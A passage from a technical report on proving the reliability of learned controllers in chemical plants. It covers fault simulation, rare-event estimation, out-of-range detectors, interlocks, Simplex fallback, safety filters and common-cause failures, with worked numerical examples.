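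Retraining also restarts the count of operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the software. The same must be true of new network weights. If the controller at Yokkaichi changed in April 2022, as one of Yokogawa's accounts suggests, the 35-day record applies to the earlier version. A controller that retrains every night never accumulates more than 24 hours, which is too little to rule out a failure every eight hours.

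The owner could instead test the retraining procedure. If n retrainings have all produced good controllers, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other knowledge gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too, or 92% after ten successes. The calculation assumes that all the retrainings are alike, and a night without problems doesn't prove that the night's model was good.

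Under the plant-safety guidelines from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, owners should update the model after any change to equipment or operating procedures. An owner who follows this advice can't keep one model forever, and will seldom accumulate many years of records for any one version.

### Why the log is thin where it matters

If the column has one two-day start-up a year, the start-up makes up only 0.5% of its minute-by-minute records. If the steam valve sticks for three hours once in five years, 180 of the 2.6 million records from that period cover the fault.

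A model can be badly wrong about those 180 records without any visible effect on its test score. If its temperature error is typically 0.1 °C but rises to 5 °C while the valve is stuck, its average error over the five years is 0.1003 °C. Engineers who remove outliers before training may also delete the stuck-valve records.

Sensor faults are even harder to learn from, because the log contains the false reading and often nothing to show that it was false. Operators usually take over during upsets, so the records show their response and not what the plant would have done under another controller. Measurements rarely cover operation near the upper limits of the equipment, and there may be none at all, which is why the Council assumes that developers will use a simulator.

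Learned controllers can behave very badly in these gaps, as the thermal runaways in Chan and colleagues' simulated reactor showed.

Montana and colleagues found a less visible fault in their controller for a marine reactor's cooling loop. The loop has two legs with four heaters each, and the controller has to keep both legs below a limit of about 338 K. The researchers fitted a decision tree to 6,000 of the controller's decisions, and it reproduced up to 97% of them using only the current temperatures of the two legs. The tree showed that the controller would turn on all eight heaters when one leg was much hotter than the other.

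The controller had never been corrected for its behaviour when the two legs differ widely in temperature, because they stay at similar temperatures in the simulator. Montana and colleagues consider the behaviour undesirable but arguably harmless for the same reason. However, although the physics of the loop keeps the real temperatures close, a failed thermometer could give a very low reading and show the controller a large difference while both legs were hot.

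### Looking for failures in a simulator

Butler and Finelli make one exception to their pessimism, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. Many process controllers are slow. One that makes a decision every 15 minutes makes 1.2 million decisions in 34 years. If a computer can simulate each decision and its effects in a tenth of a second, it can simulate all 34 years in 33 hours.

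Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually need more computation per decision, and that testers also need time to check each result. For a plant, the larger problem is that the simulation may leave out equipment faults. If the simulator's valves never stick and its thermometers never fail, 34 simulated years without a failure show only that the controller works when the equipment does.

A hazard study can supply the missing faults. In a hazard and operability study, one common method, engineers go through the plant pipe by pipe and ask what could cause no flow, too much flow, reverse flow, and so on. Each credible cause becomes a fault to simulate, such as the top thermometer freezing at its last reading, the reflux valve sticking, or the cooling water stopping. Simulating 30 faults at five severities from 20 starting conditions takes 3,000 runs, or about eight hours at ten seconds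 a run. Testing every pair of faults takes 217,500 runs, or 25 days.

Testing the existing controller on the same faults gives a baseline. If it also fails when the cooling water stops, the plant needs an interlock for that fault whichever controller it uses.

*Adaptive stress testing*, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for combinations of disturbances that nobody listed. A second learning algorithm controls the simulated disturbances. It is rewarded for making the plant fail and penalised for using improbable disturbances. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, the penalty is half the sum of z², where z is the size of each disturbance in standard deviations.

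Suppose the column floods after either one feed upset of five standard deviations or four successive upsets of two standard deviations each. The penalties are 12.5 and 8, so the second sequence is about 90 (e^4.5) times as probable. The algorithm would learn to select it, and engineers could replay the run to see where the controller went wrong. A search that finds no failure doesn't establish that the controller is sound, because the search may have been poor.

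### Estimating a very small probability

*Importance splitting* estimates how often a rare failure occurs by breaking it into several less rare steps. Suppose engineers want the probability that the column's top temperature rises 15 °C above its set point during a day. They choose intermediate levels at 5 and 10 °C, and whenever a simulated day reaches one, they save the complete state of the simulator and start several new runs from it, with fresh random disturbances for the rest of that day.

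| Stage | Starting point | Runs | Runs that reach the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal operation | 1,000 | 50 reach 5 °C (5%) |
| 2 | The 50 saved states, 20 runs from each | 1,000 | 40 reach 10 °C (4%) |
| 3 | The 40 saved states, 25 runs from each | 1,000 | 30 reach 15 °C (3%) |

The estimated probability is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.00006 a day, or one failure in about 46 years. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 days to produce 30 failures, and in 3,000 days it would most likely produce none. If all the runs were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 27%. The real error is larger because runs that start from the same saved state share a history.

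The levels have to mark real progress towards the failure. If a pump seizes and the column floods within a minute, the temperature gives no earlier warning, so splitting on temperature gains nothing. It is better to simulate such a fault directly and multiply:

failures per year = (fault rate) × (probability that the fault leads to a failure).

For example, if the top thermometer freezes once every 20 years and the controller then overheats the column in 30% of cases, the column will overheat 0.015 times a year, or about once every 67 years.

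The simulation supplies the 30%, but the fault rate has to come from elsewhere. If the thermometer actually freezes once every five years instead of once every 20, the answer becomes one failure in 17 years, and further simulation won't reveal the mistake. The calculation also assumes that any fault missing from the list never happens. Maintenance records help, but the rule of three applies to them too. If a plant has ten similar thermometers and no recorded freeze in five years, it has 50 thermometer-years of records. These rule out only rates above 0.06 a year for each thermometer, which is higher than the 0.05 a year assumed in the example.

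Errors in the simulator also multiply across the splitting stages. If it understates the probability at each of the three stages by a factor of two, the true probability is eight times the estimate, and an estimate of one failure in 46 years should be one in less than six years. The simulator is probably least accurate at the upper levels, because the log has few records there to check it against.

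### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

No list of faults is complete, so it helps if the controller can detect when conditions differ from those in its training data. In example 5-1 of the Council's practical examples, ENEOS and Preferred Networks required their system to output "this is an unknown field" when the plant leaves the system's training range. This requirement matters more here than in the JSR example because this system's settings go directly to the plant, whereas operators reviewed each proposal in the JSR example.

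The simplest detector checks whether each measurement lies within its recorded range, but it misses unfamiliar combinations. In the column's log, pressure and top temperature rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of, say, 0.9. Suppose the pressure is now two standard deviations above average and the temperature two below. Each value is common, but the combination is very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account. If a and b are the two deviations, measured in standard deviations,

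D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

D² is 4.2 when both measurements are two standard deviations high, and 80 when one is two standard deviations high and the other is two standard deviations low. If the data follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 13.8 in one record in a thousand. A detector with that threshold would accept the first case and flag the second.

The companies chose to limit the more dangerous of a detector's two possible errors, which is judging that the plant is within the trained range when it isn't. A detector can make this error often and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose conditions are unfamiliar for 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A detector that catches 90% of those hours and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others is right 97.9% of the time, while one that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. The owner should therefore ask what share of unfamiliar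 hours the detector misses, which is 10% for the first and 100% for the second.

With the first detector, false alarms would also return the column to the incumbent for 173 hours of familiar conditions a year, about twice as long as the unfamiliar conditions last. A stricter threshold would miss fewer unfamiliar hours but cause more false alarms.

Measuring the miss rate requires examples of unfamiliar conditions, which are scarce. Engineers can create some by leaving one feedstock or one season out of the training data and checking whether the detector flags it. Simulated faults can supply more extreme cases, which matter because some detectors, such as Feng's measure of disagreement between networks, become less reliable far from the training data. A thermometer stuck at a normal value may escape detection because its readings still resemble the training data.

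### How an interlock changes the calculation

With an independent interlock in place, a controller failure leads to an accident only if the interlock fails too. Brown gives the formula:

accidents per year = (demands on the interlock per year) × (probability that it fails on demand).

A SIL 1 interlock fails on 1 to 10% of demands, and a SIL 2 interlock on 0.1 to 1%. Suppose the owner will tolerate one accident in 1,000 years and considers only demands that the controller causes. After four years without such a demand, the owner can assume a rate of at most 0.75 a year. The interlock can then fail on at most 0.13% of demands, which requires a very good SIL 2 device. If the owner could show that demands occur at most once in ten years, a failure probability of 1% would be enough. But showing that would take 30 years without a demand, so buying the better interlock is much quicker.

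The 35-day trial doesn't support even the first calculation. These failure probabilities apply to interlocks with no more than about one demand a year, and the trial doesn't rule out 31 demands a year. At that rate, IEC 61508 treats the interlock as in continuous use and applies the stricter hourly targets.

An operator is a weaker safeguard than an interlock. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, or at best one in a hundred if the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good. Having someone in the control room watch for bad valve movements therefore usually reduces the accident rate by a factor of ten.

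The Council applies similar reasoning to learned controllers. In its general example of a system that optimises operation, the owner can set a low risk-avoidance level for the learned part if there are reliable independent safeguards, so the developer doesn't have to bring the rate of dangerous outputs close to zero. The Council adds that this judgement must be made separately for each plant.

### Output limits and fallback

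The simplest safeguard is a limit on the controller's output. Engineers might restrict the reflux valve to between 35 and 45% and allow it to move by at most one percentage point every ten minutes. Whatever the network computes, the valve takes at least 50 minutes to move from 40% to either limit, which gives operators time to notice a problem.

Output limits also reduce what engineers have to test. If the column remains safe with the reflux and steam valves held at each combination of their extremes, many possible faults in the network no longer matter. But a controller that moves a valve back and forth in time with the column's natural swings can do more harm than one that holds it at a limit, so the tests should include oscillations.

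A more flexible safeguard, called the Simplex design, lets the candidate run freely but hands control back to a trusted controller before the process becomes unsafe. A monitor switches between the two. The trusted controller is a simple one that engineers understand well, and the incumbent is a natural choice. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor switches in time and that the incumbent can recover the process, and they can judge the candidate on performance.

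Switching in time is harder than it sounds. Suppose a reactor's temperature deviation y grows by 5% a minute, because the reaction releases more heat as it warms. The cooling valve adds an effect w:

next y = 1.05 × y + w.

w is −0.5 °C with the valve fully open and +1 °C with it closed. Full cooling can reverse the rise only while 0.05 × y is less than 0.5, so the incumbent can recover only from deviations below 10 °C.

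Suppose the equipment can tolerate 15 °C. If the monitor hands over to the incumbent at 12 °C, the temperature still passes 15 °C about 19 minutes later, even though the incumbent opens the valve fully. The monitor must also allow for the candidate closing the valve in the next minute, so it has to switch by about 8.5 °C. If its measurement is a minute old, it has to switch by 7.2 °C.

A hand-over can also fail because the incumbent isn't ready. A PID loop that has been idle for weeks may have integral windup. Operators who have seldom run the column since the candidate took over may need several minutes to work out what is happening, and they will get control when the column is already difficult to run.

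### Filters that correct single actions

A *predictive safety filter* intervenes less drastically. At each step, it uses a model of the plant to check whether the candidate's action would still leave a way to keep the process within its limits. If so, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest action that passes the check.

In the reactor example, suppose the deviation is 9 °C and the candidate commands the cooling valve to close. The next deviation would be 10.45 °C, which is too high to recover from. Without taking control away from the candidate, the filter can reduce the valve's effect from +1 to +0.5 °C, so that the deviation reaches 9.95 °C and full cooling can still bring it down.

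This works only if the model is right. If the deviation actually grows by 8% a minute, full cooling can reverse it only below 6.25 °C, and the filter has just allowed a runaway. Disturbances also shrink the safe region. If they can add up to 0.3 °C every minute, the filter can guarantee recovery only below 4 °C, even if the model's growth rate is correct. The owner no longer has to validate every response of the network, but does have to validate the model close to the limits, where the log has the fewest records.

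Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tried to learn the correction from the log itself. They used a simulated polymerisation reactor with one start-up task and two changes of product grade. For each of the three tasks, the log contained 100 runs under conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings.

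The researchers trained a neural network to predict a cost, the sum of the errors in polymer concentration and temperature, from the reactor's state and the proposed action. They built the network so that the cost is always a convex function of the action, which means that it has no false low points in which a search could get stuck. At each step, the method moves the controller's action a short way downhill:

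corrected action = action − η × (slope of the predicted cost),

where η sets the step size. They applied this to a controller that imitated the log and to one trained by implicit Q-learning. In the table, 0 is the worst logged run of each task and 100 is the best.

| Average score | Start-up | Lower polymer concentration | Higher polymer concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
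| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the poor imitator but hardly changed the good controller's average. In the start-up, the good controller's average fell slightly, while its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1. An owner concerned about rare failures might accept that trade-off, although the worst score depends on a single run.

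For the change to a higher concentration, an ordinary neural network predicted the cost much more accurately than the convex one, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.73. But corrections based on the ordinary network worked less well. The two networks often called for opposite changes to the coolant temperature, one raising it and the other lowering it. The ordinary network seems to have predicted the cost mainly from the reactor's state and made little use of the action, much like the cooling models that scored well without using the actions.

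The method is a weaker safeguard than its title suggests. The cost measures distance from the set points and contains no safety limit. The method corrects every action, good or bad, and nothing guarantees that the result is safe. With the imitator, the correction made the reactor respond faster but caused some overshoot, and the researchers had to tune the step size to avoid instability. The cost network learned from the same log as the controllers, so it has the same gaps.

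### Shared sensors and shared blind spots

Multiplying the failure rates of a controller and an interlock is valid only if they fail independently. In the earlier example, the top thermometer froze once in 20 years and the controller then overheated the column in 30% of cases, which gives one accident in about 67 years. An interlock with its own thermometer and a 1% chance of failing on demand would reduce this to one in about 6,700 years. If the interlock shared the controller's thermometer, it would receive the same normal-looking reading and never act. The accident rate would then stay at one in 67 years, and a more reliable interlock would not lower it.

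Sensors are the most obvious link, but HSE also lists power supplies, wiring routes, buildings, maintenance procedures and staff. If one technician calibrates both thermometers with the same faulty instrument, both will be wrong.

Two learned components can have the same weakness even if they share no equipment. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Having several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because the same inputs were difficult for every team.

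Suppose a controller and the network that checks it each fail in 1% of situations. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. But if all the failures fall within the same difficult 2% of situations, and each network independently fails in half of those, both fail together 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often. An unusual feed could easily be difficult for two networks that learned from the same log. A relief valve avoids this problem because it opens under pressure and needs no data.

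### Poor control inside the limits

Safeguards prevent the process from leaving its permitted range, but they do nothing to improve control within it. If the column normally uses 60 tonnes of steam a day at €30 a tonne, a controller that uses 4% more costs an extra €26,000 a year without triggering an interlock. A controller can also make off-specification product while every temperature and pressure stays in range.

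The owner therefore still has to compare the candidate with the incumbent on yield, energy and quality. All the safeguards should be active during the comparison, since the plant will run that way. The results will then reflect both the candidate and its safeguards, just as results from advisory operation partly reflect the operators. If a filter changes 10% of the candidate's actions during a trial, a good yield may be due as much to the filter as to the network.

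Engineers should record every safeguard intervention, including the action that the candidate proposed. These records show how often the candidate would have left the permitted range without the safeguard. More frequent interventions also suggest that the plant or its feed has changed, even if no limit has yet been crossed.
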